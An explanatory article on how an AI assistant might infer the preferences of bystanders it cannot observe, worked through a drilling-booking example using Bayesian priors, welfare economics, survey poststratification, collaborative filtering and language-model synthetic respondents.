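# Inferring the preferences of people who never interact with an AI assistant

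## Who the bystanders are and what an assistant needs to know about them

An AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person who instructs it in ordinary language. Early assistants did little more than answer questions, but current ones also send email, book tradespeople, move meetings and negotiate prices. These actions affect people who gave no instructions, such as a colleague whose meeting moves, a landlord who receives a letter, or a family living next door to where a plumber is working. An assistant that gives those people any weight has to estimate what they want, usually from very little information. It can ask its user, but it can rarely ask the family next door and may have no record that they exist.

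The *user* is the person an assistant works for and takes instructions from. A *bystander* is a person who does not use the assistant but is affected by its actions or appears in its data. Some papers use "non-user" or "third party" instead. The definition includes data because a user's inbox, contact list and photographs are full of other people. A bystander can also be someone the user knows. When Mara's assistant picks a restaurant for Mara and her sister, the sister is a bystander.

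Here, a *preference* is how much a person would rather have one outcome than another. It has a strength as well as a direction, and the strength matters. Almost nobody likes the sound of a drill at 7 a.m., so the direction is easy to guess. The strength varies from flat to flat, because the noise might briefly annoy one neighbor but wake another who works nights.

### The missing evidence

Most formal work on how machines could learn human goals starts with a person's behaviour. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced the *assistance game* in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In it, a human and a machine share an objective that only the human knows, and the machine infers it from the human's behaviour. If Mara turns down two early appointments, her assistant should raise its probability that she dislikes mornings, because she could have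 accepted them.

Later versions of the game have several *principals*, meaning people on whose behalf the machine acts. In the one that Arnaud Fickinger, Russell and colleagues described in 2020, the humans first do work that brings each of them a payoff. The machine infers their preferences from that work and then acts to raise their total payoff. Every human in this game still makes a move, unlike a neighbour who has never used the system.

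An assistant can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, to infer a person's preferences from their behaviour. It starts with a *prior*, the probabilities it gives to the person's possible preferences before it has any evidence about them. It multiplies each probability by how likely the observed behaviour would be if the person had that preference, then rescales the results to add up to one. These revised probabilities are the *posterior*. If the assistant has observed no behaviour from a neighbour, for example, it has nothing to multiply by, so its posterior for that neighbour equals its prior.

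The lack of complaints from the building is evidence of the neighbours' preferences only if they had something to complain about and someone to complain to, and neighbours who have never heard of the booking have had neither.

Some bystanders are easier to learn about than the neighbours in Mara's building. The other side in a price negotiation makes offers, and the recipient of an email may write back, so an assistant can learn from them in roughly the way it learns from its user.

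### What the companies tell their assistants

Two of the largest AI developers publish long documents on how their models should behave, and both cover people the model does not work for. The companies acknowledge that their models' actual behaviour can fall short of these documents.

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a text it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), uses "principals" for the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act: Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users. It distinguishes them from "those whose interests Claude should give weight to", a group that includes third parties. Claude should therefore consider a bystander's interests without treating their instructions as having authority.

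Askell and colleagues describe in some detail what Claude should attend to when helping a principal: immediate desires, deeper goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing. Their guidance on everyone else is less detailed and has two parts. The first covers people who are present in the conversation, such as the other party when Claude translates or negotiates for someone. Claude should be honest and considerate toward that person, but "without representing their interests in the negotiation". The second covers harm to anyone at all, including Mara's neighbours. When a user's wishes conflict with the wellbeing of third parties, they want Claude to behave like a contractor who builds what clients want but respects the "safety codes that protect others".

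The comparison fits a drilling job very well, and it also shows where the difficulty lies. Although the safety code is written down, nobody has recorded which neighbours work nights.

For cases that no code settles, the same document lists factors that bear on how heavily a potential harm should weigh. They include the harm's probability, severity and reversibility, how many people it affects, whether they consented, how vulnerable they are, and whether Claude is its direct cause. Probability, severity and number of people are the inputs to an ordinary expected-loss calculation, but consent and direct causation are harder to include, and the document leaves the final weighing to judgement.

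The constitution generally holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own judgement than for what someone explicitly asked it to do. If Mara says "book the 7 a.m. slot", the early start is her choice. If she says "get someone in to drill on Tuesday" and the assistant picks 7 a.m., the assistant bears more of the responsibility. The constitution also says that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe. An assistant that always chose the quietest hour would inconvenience Mara for the sake of a courtesy her neighbours might not need.

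According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a principle on controlling side effects to its counterpart, the Model Spec, in September 2025, as its models began to take actions in the world. In the October edition, OpenAI (2025) told the model to favour approaches that are "minimally disruptive — to the user, as well as non-users" and, where possible, easy to reverse. It also asked the model to consider the plausible preferences of several parties, including third parties, when interpreting its instructions. On that reading, the neighbours' preferences matter partly as a clue to what Mara meant, since most people who ask for a driller don't want to fall out with their neighbours.

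The 2025 edition also barred the assistant from asking the neighbours on its own initiative. In OpenAI's example of a user in a difficult situation with a peer, the assistant could suggest ways to approach the peer but was never to message the peer unprompted. By the same logic, Mara's assistant could offer to put a note through ten doors but could not do it without her agreement. The assistant was also not to act as an enforcer of morality, so any consideration it gave the neighbours had to fit within the job Mara gave it.

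On 29 October 2026 OpenAI replaced this text with an edition organised around five values. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, gives as one reason that models must "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don’t explicitly address", and most situations involving bystanders are of this kind. One of the five values is care, which includes "attending to the circumstances of those affected", according to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another is harm minimisation, which includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. OpenAI also revised the side-effects guidance, according to the copy of its notes in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, so the phrases from 2025 are best read as earlier guidance.

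The change in substance is probably modest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two editions and found them "philosophically and practically similar". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises the new worked examples more sharply, saying that several considerations already settle the answers to many of them, so they teach little about hard cases. A booking that suits the user but might wake the neighbours is a hard case. To attend to the circumstances of the people affected, or to foresee the consequences for them, the assistant first has to estimate what those circumstances are.

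### How little a decision requires

That estimate can be much smaller than a portrait of a person. To choose between two appointment times, the assistant does not need to know a neighbour's name, job, politics or taste in music. It needs to know whether, and how strongly, that person would mind one particular action. Someone who works nights and someone with a newborn may mind the drill equally for quite different reasons, and the booking should come out the same for both. (There are approaches that ask for even less. *Empowerment*, a measure of how much a person's own actions influence what happens next, can be computed without knowing the person's goals at all.)

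Mara needs some drilling done in her flat, and the contractor can come at 7 a.m. or 11 a.m. The early slot is worth 30 points to her, perhaps because she can then get to work on time, and the late slot is worth 0. The building has ten other flats with one neighbour in each, and the assistant knows nothing about the neighbours. Each neighbour either minds drilling at 7 a.m. badly and loses 20 points if it happens, or hardly minds and loses 1. Nobody minds drilling at 11 a.m.

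Two more quantities turn this into a decision. The *welfare weight* is the number by which a bystander's gain or loss is multiplied before it is compared with the user's. It is 0.5 here, so a loss of 20 points to a neighbour counts as much as a loss of 10 to Mara. How large the weight ought to be is a separate question in ethics, and the example simply fixes it. The *expected loss* is the loss under each possible preference, averaged by how probable each preference is. If *p* is the probability that a given neighbour minds badly, that neighbour's expected loss is

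$$20p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 19p.$$

A neighbour who minds badly loses 20 points, and one who doesn't loses 1. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a neighbour minds badly, the expected loss is 2.9 points, although no actual neighbour would lose that amount.

The rule is then to take the 7 a.m. slot only if Mara's gain exceeds the weighted sum of her neighbours' expected losses:

$$30 > 0.5 \times (L_1 + L_2 + \dots + L_{10}),$$

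where each *L* is one neighbour's expected loss. The 11 a.m. slot drops out because it gives Mara nothing and costs the neighbours nothing.

The right choice under the rule depends on how much the neighbours mind. If all ten hardly mind, their losses add up to 10, the weighted figure is 5, and Mara should have her early start. If all ten mind badly, the weighted figure is 100 and she should not. Suppose the assistant could see everyone's type. With two neighbours who mind badly and eight who hardly do, the weighted loss is 24, and 7 a.m. is still the better choice. With three and seven it is 33.5, and 11 a.m. is better. The choice therefore depends only on whether at least three neighbours would mind badly, not on which ones.

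Without that knowledge, the assistant has to work with probabilities. If it gives all ten neighbours the same *p*, the weighted loss is 5 + 95*p*, which reaches 30 when *p* is 25/95, or about 0.26. The rule gives 7 a.m. below that threshold and 11 a.m. above it. An assistant that is confident *p* is between 5% and 15% doesn't need a more precise estimate, because it would book 7 a.m. anywhere in that range.

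Evidence about one person often leaves the decision unchanged too. Suppose the assistant starts from a *p* of 0.1 for everybody, which gives a weighted loss of 14.5. It then learns that the neighbour on the second floor has put up a notice asking for quiet mornings, and raises that neighbour's probability to 0.8. The weighted loss rises to about 21, still short of the 30 needed to move the booking to 11 a.m. A similar notice from a second neighbour would bring it to about 28, and only a third would change the booking. Whether a fact about a stranger is worth collecting depends on how close the decision already is, and for many everyday errands it will not be close.

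The sum also doesn't depend on whether the neighbours resemble one another. A building full of students and one with a random mix of tenants can have the same *p* for every flat, and so the same expected total, but the actual total will vary much more in the student building. Somebody who cared especially about avoiding the worst mornings would want a different rule.

The points are a rough measure. They assume that a loss of 20 to a neighbour and a gain of 20 to Mara are the same size, a comparison that economists and philosophers have long disputed and that an assistant cannot check by observation. Two types of neighbour is also a crude division, since real people will fall between hardly minding and minding badly, and a few will mind by far more than 20 points. The points also measure how much people mind, which can differ from the interests and wellbeing that Anthropic's authors write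 about. A heavy sleeper, for example, might not mind noise that is bad for him. A finer scale would change the numbers but not the form of the rule, which would still need a probability for each neighbour. For ten people who have done nothing the assistant can observe, that probability has to come from something other than their behaviour.

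## What to assume when nothing is known about a person

An assistant that knows nothing about a neighbour still has to estimate how likely he is to mind the drill. It could treat all strangers alike because it cannot tell them apart. It could list the preferences a person might have and consider each equally likely. It could also assume that other people resemble its user, or rely on needs that nearly everybody shares, such as sleep. These approaches all sound reasonable, but they lead to different bookings in Mara's building.

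### Sharing something out between strangers

The best-known formal result comes from economics. In *The Economics of Control* (1944), Abba Lerner argued that a fixed income should be divided equally among people when nobody knows how much satisfaction each would get from it.

The proof for two people is short. Ann and Ben share a sum *M*. One of them has the utility function *U*, a rule that turns income into satisfaction, and the other has *V*. Both functions are concave, meaning that an extra dollar never adds more satisfaction than the dollar before it. Nobody knows which function belongs to whom, so each of the two matchings has a probability of one half. If Ann receives *x*, total satisfaction is *U*(*x*) + *V*(*M* − *x*) under one matching and *V*(*x*) + *U*(*M* − *x*) under the other. Writing *S* for the sum *U* + *V*, the expected total is

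$$\tfrac{1}{2}S(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}S(M-x).$$

*S* is the same for Ann and Ben, and it is concave because it is the sum of two concave functions. The average of a concave function's values at two points is never more than its value at the midpoint. The midpoint between *x* and *M* − *x* is always *M*/2, so the expected total can never exceed *S*(*M*/2), which an equal split achieves.

In *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity*, the philosopher Rush Stewart (2021) has two people share $100, where one gets satisfaction equal to the amount received and the other gets its square root. An equal split yields a total satisfaction of 57.07, whichever person is which. Giving one person $99.75 and the other 25 cents yields 100.25 if the large share goes to the person whose satisfaction equals the amount, and 10.24 if it goes to the other. Compared with an equal split, the possible gain is about 43 and the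 possible loss about 47, so at even odds the unequal split has a slightly lower expected total.

Friedman (1947), in *Lerner on the Economics of Control*, listed five assumptions that Lerner's conclusion depends on: that one can compare and add different people's satisfactions, that each person cares only about his own income, that income is unrelated to the capacity to enjoy it, that extra income matters less the more one has, and that dividing the total differently does not change its size. Lerner admitted that the last was false. Meade (1945), in *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"*, admired the proof because it works "although we cannot directly compare the satisfactions of different individuals". The two readings are compatible because the proof assumes there is a fact about whether Ann enjoys money more than Ben does, but does not require anyone to know it.

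Friedman thought Lerner's appeal to "equal ignorance" was loose, so he replaced it with a third assumption, that income is independent of people's capacity to enjoy it. If people are grouped by that capacity, every group then has the same average income. Equalising income within each group raises the group's total satisfaction, and since the averages match, everyone ends up with the same amount. This replaces a statement about the planner's ignorance with a factual claim that can be wrong. A similar assumption about noise in a block of flats would be wrong if the people who mind noise most had already taken the flats furthest from the street.

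The theorem is most useful to an assistant when there is a burden to divide. Suppose Mara's job takes four hours, and the contractor can drill from either of two walls, each shared with a different neighbour. If each extra hour is harder to bear than the last, and the assistant has no idea which neighbour minds more, the same argument gives two hours of drilling from each wall.

Lerner's argument helps much less with the choice between 7 a.m. and 11 a.m. The early slot burdens all ten neighbours for Mara's benefit, and since the assistant knows what the slot is worth to her, it cannot treat her as interchangeable with them. Lerner's planner also knows more than the assistant does. He knows which utility functions exist in the population, but not who has which, whereas the assistant doesn't know how many neighbours mind badly. If it knew that exactly three of the ten did, it could book 11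 a.m. with confidence even without knowing which three, because the weighted loss would be 33.5 against Mara's 30.

Most of the later argument has been about the equal probabilities. The economist I. M. D. Little wrote that "from complete ignorance nothing but complete ignorance can follow", and J. de V. Graaff said much the same. Sen (1973), in *On Ignorance and Equal Distribution*, met the objection with a version that uses no probabilities. It assumes only that anyone might have any of the utility functions and that none of the functions falls without limit. An equal split then has the best worst case. The two-person proof already shows why: the worse of the two matchings can't beat their average, and the average can't beat the equal split. (Whether to judge actions by their worst case at all is a separate question about how to act on uncertain estimates.)

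Thistle (2007), in *Generalized Probabilistic Egalitarianism*, relaxed several conditions at once, including equal probabilities, a fixed total and having as many utility functions as people. But the less one assumes about measuring and comparing satisfactions, the more one has to know about who has which utility function.

Stewart's own version accepts the objection by Little and Graaff. He represents complete ignorance by the set of all probabilities, so the chance that Ann has *U* can be anything from 0 to 1. "Choose the highest expected total" then has no single meaning, and Stewart examines six rules that could replace it. Five of them, all but the most optimistic, permit the equal split, but three of those five also permit the split of $99.75 and 25 cents. Only the two most cautious rules require the equal split, and only if society is strictly averse to inequality.

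An assistant that adopted this prior would also be unable to learn from evidence, a problem statisticians call belief inertia. The chance that a neighbour minds a lot could be anything from 0 to 1, so the weighted loss in Mara's building could be anything from 5 to 100, a range that includes the threshold of 30. A notice asking for quiet mornings multiplies the odds that the neighbour minds, but if the odds could have been anything before, they can still be anything afterwards. Stewart points out that this is harmless in a thought experiment about justice, where nobody expects to learn anything. An assistant does expect to learn, so it needs a prior that evidence can change.

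### Equal chances for every type

When there is no reason to favour one preference over another, the simplest prior gives every preference on a list the same probability. This is the principle of insufficient reason, or principle of indifference, which *Naive Diversification Preferences and their Representation* (2016) traces to Bernoulli in 1738 and Bayes in 1763.

Mara's building has two types of neighbour, one that loses 1 point and one that loses 20. If both types are equally likely, the expected loss per flat is 10.5 points. Over ten flats, at a welfare weight of 0.5, the weighted loss is 52.5 points. This is more than the 30 points Mara gains, so the assistant books 11 a.m.

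Now suppose somebody draws up the list a little more carefully. Some neighbours will be out at 7 a.m. and lose nothing, others will barely notice and lose 1, and others will grumble and lose 2. The fourth type still loses 20. With equal chances for each of the four, the expected loss is

$$\frac{0 + 1 + 2 + 20}{4} = 5.75,$$

and the weighted total is 28.75. The assistant books 7 a.m.

Describing the easy-going neighbours in more detail lowered the chance of a neighbour who minds badly from a half to a quarter, just under the tipping point of about 0.26. The neighbours were the same in both calculations, and the assistant had learned nothing new about them. Describing the neighbours who suffer in more detail would push the result the other way. With losses of 1, 10, 20 and 30 points, for example, the weighted total is over 76. The person writing the list can therefore get either booking using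 only accurate descriptions.

In *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (1979), the economist Eric Maskin discusses a condition that would avoid this, called the deletion of repetitious states. It requires that the choice stay the same if someone splits one possibility into several with identical consequences. Maskin thinks this captures complete ignorance better than any other condition on his list. The equal-chances rule violates it. If the extra types in Mara's building all lost exactly 1 point, the total would still drop to 28.75.

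Rules that meet the condition exist, but they are crude. By a theorem of Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz that Maskin restates, any rule that meets it and a few mild requirements can depend only on the best and worst outcome of each option. For the 7 a.m. slot, the best outcome is a net gain of 25 points, with ten neighbours who hardly mind, and the worst is a net loss of 70. The assistant would have to ignore everything between those two figures, including how many neighbours are likely to mind, so the booking would depend only on how optimistic the assistant is.

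Assigning equal chances makes more sense when the possibilities are people instead of preferences. If there is a pram in the hallway of a building with ten flats and nothing to show whose it is, each flat has a one-in-ten chance of housing the baby. The flats can be counted, and describing them in more detail doesn't change their number.

### Starting from oneself

People who have to guess what a stranger wants often ask what they would want in the stranger's place. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) applied this method to a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The program uses its own experience to estimate how good it would be to swap places with another creature. It then averages that estimate with the value of its real position, using weights set by a "selfishness" setting.

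In one test, a simulated robot shared a small grid with a wandering cat. Either could injure the other in a collision, and the robot earned a point for every step it kept running. A fully selfish robot did well by injuring the cat, since the cat was the only danger. Less selfish robots injured it less often and took longer to learn to survive. In the other test, a robot and a human collected batteries, each worth less than the one before, and the split was most equal when the robot gave itself and the human equal weight.

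Projection was bound to work here because the designers made collisions bad for both parties and batteries equally valuable to both. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that physical harm is bad for most creatures but two people can disagree about whether a food is delicious or disgusting. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) similarly objects that feeding another agent's situation into one's own decision network assumes that both have similar tasks.

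A more recent experiment relaxed the assumption a little. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained groups of agents that could see what the others did but not what reward they got. Each agent learned a model of its own reward and applied it to the others. In a game where some agents must clean a river so that apples grow for everyone, these agents produced about as much as agents that could see the true rewards. When two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1, the agents that applied their own reward model still divided the apples more evenly than those that saw the true rewards, with a similar total. But no group, with either method, gave more apples to the agents that valued them more. The test was also mild, since every agent liked apples and their valuations differed by a factor of two, while those of Mara's neighbours differ by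 a factor of twenty.

A booking assistant doesn't sleep, so its own rewards are a poor guide to the preferences of people who could lose sleep. It is more natural to project from Mara's preferences. Psychologists have studied this kind of projection for decades under the name *false-consensus effect*. In the best-known experiment, Lee Ross and colleagues asked Stanford students in 1977 to walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "Repent!". Those who agreed guessed that about 62% of students would agree, while those who refused guessed 29%. Ross and colleagues took the gap as evidence of bias.

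The psychologist Robyn Dawes thought this was a mistake. In *A message from psychologists to economists* (1999), Dawes compares the students to two people who each draw one chip from a bag of unknown contents. One draws blue and the other red, so they should give different estimates of how many chips are blue. If one draw should not change an estimate, neither should the next, and by the same reasoning a sample of 100,000 would count for nothing. A person's own response is one draw from the population, so there is no reason to ignore it.

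The size of the adjustment follows from Bayes' rule. Let *q* be the share of people who mind early drilling badly, and suppose every value of *q* from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. Learning that one person minds makes each value more likely in proportion to *q*, so the chance that the next person minds is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q \cdot q \, dq}{\int_0^1 q \, dq} = \frac{1/3}{1/2} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

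In general, if *k* out of *n* people mind, the chance for the next is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

Suppose the assistant knows that Mara minds noise, because she once emailed her landlord about drilling upstairs at 7 a.m. Each neighbour then has a two-thirds chance of minding badly and an expected loss of 13.7 points. The weighted total is about 68, so the assistant books 11 a.m. If it instead knows that Mara sleeps through anything, the chance drops to one third and the total to about 37, but it still books 11 a.m. Mara's own feelings don't affect the booking because it is determined by another equal-chances prior, the starting assumption that every share of people who mind is equally likely. Knowing of two people who don't mind, and none who do, would be enough to lower the chance to a quarter and move the booking to 7 a.m.

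One person's reaction should count for much less when the assistant has other information. If it started with a belief equivalent to surveying twenty people and finding two who mind, learning that Mara minds would raise the estimated chance that another person minds only from 10% to 14%, and the assistant would keep 7 a.m.

People give their own choice more weight than a single observation deserves when they estimate what others would do. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, repeated the sign question on paper and told students about other participants, all of whom had agreed to wear it. At first, students who would have agreed and those who would have refused differed by about 20 percentage points in their estimates of how many people would agree. After hearing about 20 of these participants, they still differed by about 15 points, although one extra observation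 among so many justifies a gap of less than 5. In another experiment, the bias persisted even when students were warned about it or shown the correct answer after each guess.

Language models can make a similar error. Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, gave four models stories from the original study, told each model which option it had chosen, and asked how many people would agree. Claude 3 Opus estimated that 60% of people would write a term paper alone when told it had chosen to do so, and 40% when told it had chosen to work in a group. Each of the four models showed such a gap in three of the four stories. These models are long out of date, and the experiment doesn't show how current ones behave. But the set-up resembles an assistant's normal working conditions, because an assistant's instructions are full of one person's choices.

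Even a perfectly calibrated assistant has to consider whether its user is representative of the relevant group. Dawes describes a study by Stephen Hoch in which ordinary consumers predicted other consumers' answers better the more they relied on their own. MBA students' answers ran opposite to those of the consumers, so relying on their own answers made their predictions less accurate. Mara may be in the students' position, because people who ask for a 7 a.m. contractor tend to be up by then, and the neighbour who works nights would never have made the booking.

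### Needs that nearly everyone shares

Bussmann and colleagues suggest a more cautious form of projection, based on the "silver rule" of not treating others in ways one would object to being treated. A program following it would project only views about what is harmful. This is close to assuming that every stranger is very likely to care about each of a short list of common needs, such as sleep, safety and undamaged property.

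Knowing what most people want is enough for some decisions. Suppose the contractor offers to save Mara half an hour by not checking the wall for a pipe that supplies the flat next door. The assistant can refuse without any data about the neighbour, because hardly anyone wants a flooded kitchen and the few exceptions wouldn't change the decision.

Sleep is harder, because everybody needs it but not everybody is asleep at 7 a.m. It was already clear that neighbours would rather not be woken, and the shared need for sleep doesn't show how many of them the drill would wake. If the assistant assumed that all ten would lose 20 points, it would turn down any early booking worth less than 100 points to Mara. Shared needs also conflict. Mara's wish to get to work on time is about her livelihood, which most people would also put on the list, and the list doesn't show how to weigh one person's income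 against another's sleep.

The main objection is that choosing what goes on the list is a value judgement. Philosophers have come up with different lists. John Rawls's "primary goods", the things he thought people want whatever else they want, include rights, opportunities, income and the basis of self-respect. Martha Nussbaum's ten central capabilities include bodily health, play and living with concern for other species. Neither list names sleep. A list that protects quiet at night but not quiet during prayer favours some households over others, and the assistant's developer will probably not notice which. The objection applies fully to a list that a company writes for itself, but it is weaker when the list comes from a public process, as building codes and local noise rules do, because the people it affects had at least some say in it.

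### Which assumption suits which decision

Treating strangers alike is defensible when the assistant has to divide a benefit or burden among people it can't tell apart, and when each additional unit of the benefit helps less or each additional unit of the burden hurts more. It doesn't help the assistant weigh strangers against a user whose wishes are known.

The assistant can justify treating every type of person as equally likely only when the list of types comes from something outside its own description, such as a count of flats. Otherwise it should try several reasonable lists. If they all lead to the same action, assuming equal chances does no harm. In Mara's case they lead to different actions, so the assistant should conclude that it has no usable estimate yet.

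An assistant can defensibly use the user's preferences as evidence of what other people want when it has nothing better and the user has no special reason to differ from the people affected. Even then, they count as only one observation. Mara's request for an early slot is an example of a special reason. Assuming that people share common needs is defensible for serious harms that almost nobody would accept, but weak for inconveniences, where people differ most.

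Drilling booked for 7 a.m. is an inconvenience for most people and a serious problem for a few. We can't tell from these priors what share of people it would badly disturb, but somebody could measure it. (The assumption that the present quiet suits the people who live with it is an inference from evidence, not a prior.)

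## Using data about whole populations

Suppose a housing agency asks 400 adults around the country how they would feel about drilling next door at 7 a.m., and 80 say they would mind badly. Nobody in Mara's building took part, but her assistant can still use the result. It can treat each neighbour as a random member of the population the agency sampled, with a 20% chance of minding badly. That 20% is a *population proxy*, a figure measured across many people that stands in for one person whom nobody measured.

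With that prior, a neighbour's expected loss is

$$0.2 \times 20 + 0.8 \times 1 = 4.8$$

points. Ten flats make 48, and the welfare weight of 0.5 reduces that to 24. This is less than the 30 points Mara gains, so the assistant books 7 a.m.

That booking may still be wrong for Mara's building. If the neighbours' preferences are independent of one another, there is about a 32% chance that three or more of them mind a lot, in which case 11 a.m. would have been better. The assistant can't tell from the survey whether this is true of her building. Across many buildings, though, the gains from booking 7 a.m. exceed the losses by an average of 6 points.

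The 20% figure is uncertain because the agency asked only 400 people. The true share probably lies between 16% and 24%, entirely below the tipping point of 26%. With 100 respondents, the range would be 12% to 28%, which includes the tipping point. The expected-loss rule gives 7 a.m. either way, since it uses only the average, but an assistant relying on the smaller survey has more reason to look for further evidence.

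### Adjusting for who lives nearby

A national figure applies to Mara's building only if the people there resemble the country's population. Political scientists have the same problem when they want to know what one town thinks and have only a national poll. According to *Bounding MrP* (2026), their standard solution is *multilevel regression and poststratification*, or MRP. *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data* (2023) credits the method to a 1997 paper by Gelman and Little. The analyst first estimates the answer for each group of people, then averages those estimates, weighting each group by its share of the town's population.

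The first step is difficult because some groups are tiny. In the invented survey below, the agency reached only ten people who work nights, and five of them would mind a lot. The true share of night workers who would mind a lot could easily be 25% or 75%.

| Group | People surveyed | Mind badly | Raw share | Pooled share | Share of Mara's district |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work regular daytime hours | 240 | 36 | 15% | 15.4% | 40% |
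| Work nights | 10 | 5 | 50% | 30.0% | 30% |
| At home with a small child | 50 | 13 | 26% | 24.3% | 10% |
| At home for other reasons | 100 | 26 | 26% | 25.0% | 20% |

A multilevel model deals with this by *partial pooling*, which moves each group's figure towards the overall average and moves small groups' figures the most. The pooled shares in the table come from a simplified version. It adds to every group 20 imaginary people who answer like the country as a whole, so four of them mind badly. For night workers the share becomes (5 + 4)/(10 + 20), or 30%. The share for the 240 daytime workers hardly changes, because 20 extra people make little difference to a group that large. *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2020) describes the two extremes, in which a group with almost no respondents gets the overall average and a very large group keeps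 its own average.

In a real analysis, the data determine the strength of the pull. *Know your population and know your model* (2019) describes a continuum from no pooling to full pooling, with the model estimating the right point on it along with everything else. If the groups differ by much more than chance would produce, they mostly keep their own averages. Real models also use several characteristics at once, so they can produce a figure for a group the survey missed entirely, as *Unit Level Modeling of Survey Data for Small Area Estimation* (2019) explains. If no night worker over 60 took part, the model combines its estimates for night workers and for people over 60.

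The second step, poststratification, is a weighted average:

$$\theta = \sum_c \pi_c \, y_c,$$

where *y* is the estimate for group *c* and *π* is that group's share of the local population, usually from a census. Mara lives next to a hospital, and 30% of the adults in her district work nights. The local estimate is therefore 0.40 × 15.4 + 0.30 × 30.0 + 0.10 × 24.3 + 0.20 × 25.0, or about 22.6%. The weighted loss rises from 24 to about 26.5, and the assistant keeps 7 a.m.

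Without pooling, the same calculation gives 28.8% and a weighted loss of 32.4, so the assistant would book 11 a.m. The choice of time depends on how much to trust data from ten night workers. Pooling is usually better, since small samples can produce extreme figures by chance, but it will understate the problem if night workers really differ that much from everyone else. A survey of a few hundred night workers could settle this without collecting any information about the people in Mara's building.

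*Bounding MrP* points out that to use MRP, the analyst must also know how many local people have each combination of characteristics. If a census reports only that 30% of adults work nights and 10% have a small child, the share to whom both apply could be anything from 0 to 10%.

The assistant applies this district-wide estimate to ten flats because it doesn't know who lives in them. If it knew that one neighbour worked nights, it could use the 30% figure for him instead, though that might be stereotyping.

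### Predicting from people with similar answers

*Collaborative filtering* predicts a person's unknown preferences from those of people who agree with that person about other things. Film recommendation systems often use it, comparing people's ratings rather than their age or occupation. Serramia, Criado and Luck (2023), in *Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms*, argue for using it in AI assistants because a person's preferences are related. Somebody who refuses to share data in one setting will probably refuse in others, and the method can use this pattern without explaining it.

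*Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms* (Serramia, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. Each person has a list of preferences from −1 (total disapproval) to 1 (total approval), with gaps for unknown preferences. The method compares two people by adding up the differences between their preferences on every item where both are known. Suppose Mara's sister is at −1 on parties in the hallway and −0.5 on early bin collections. A stranger at −1 and 0 is 0.5 away from her, and one at 1 and 1 is 3.5 away. To predict what the sister thinks of early drilling, the method averages the views on drilling of the people closest to her by this measure.

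Researchers tested whether a person's preferences could be predicted from the answers of similar people, using a survey in which 1,737 people rated on a five-point scale how acceptable it would be for a smart speaker to share various kinds of data. They hid some of the answers of 347 participants and used about 71 of each participant's other answers to find similar people. The predictions were off by 0.60 points on average, compared with 1.04 for the average answer of all participants and 1.61 for random guesses. For the 100 people with the most varied answers, the error was 0.75, compared with 1.29 for the overall average.

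Having 71 known answers per person accounts for roughly all of the improvement from 1.04 to 0.60, and the assistant has none for Mara's neighbours. Serramia and colleagues deliberately leave the distance between two people undefined when they have no answered question in common, so no one counts as similar to a neighbour and the assistant falls back on the population average. Collaborative filtering could help with bystanders the assistant knows more about, such as Mara's sister or a colleague who appears in her calendar every week, if the assistant may properly keep a record of their preferences.

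### Language models as survey respondents

Nobody runs a survey for every small decision, so some people ask a language model what the public would say instead. Researchers call the results synthetic respondents or silicon samples, and several companies sell them.

The usual method is to prompt a model to answer survey questions as a particular person. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, gave a model 31 facts about one real participant in the European Social Survey, including country, age, education, health and 21 answers about personal values. They told the model to play this person and choose one of the listed answers to a survey question. Repeating this with thousands of profiles yields a simulated survey. In a variant, the model gives the probability of each answer instead of choosing one.

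Developers can also *fine-tune* a model (train it further) on real survey answers. *Aplaud* (2026) does this for individuals, using a person's past answers to predict their answers to new questions. Like collaborative filtering, this method needs past answers, which most bystanders have never given.

The tests of the last two years give different results for population averages, for how widely answers spread, and for individuals.

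In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested four models on ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. They measured the gap between simulated and real answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. On the American questions, the models scored between 0.056 and 0.090 when they gave one answer per profile, and between 0.011 and 0.023, very close to the human distribution, when they gave probabilities. The pattern held for the World Values Survey, except with the smallest model, which mostly failed to produce usable probabilities. An assistant that needs a prior should therefore ask a model what share of people would mind something, rather than ask it to play one person.

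A team led by researchers at the London School of Economics and New York University compared one commercial simulator with seven online sampling services, using 7,755 British participants. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* that the simulated results closely matched those of the human panels.

Most recent tests are less encouraging. In *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, from the survey firm Verasight, Morris and Leff put the same questions to 2,000 American adults and to a matched synthetic sample. The synthetic answers did not reproduce the human pattern on either political or non-political questions. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its test on the 2026 US Senate elections can be checked against the public results. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*,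 synthetic data missed the margin in 14 races by 8.3 points, while polling averages missed by 6.4. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026) also found that simulated surveys estimate the public mood poorly.

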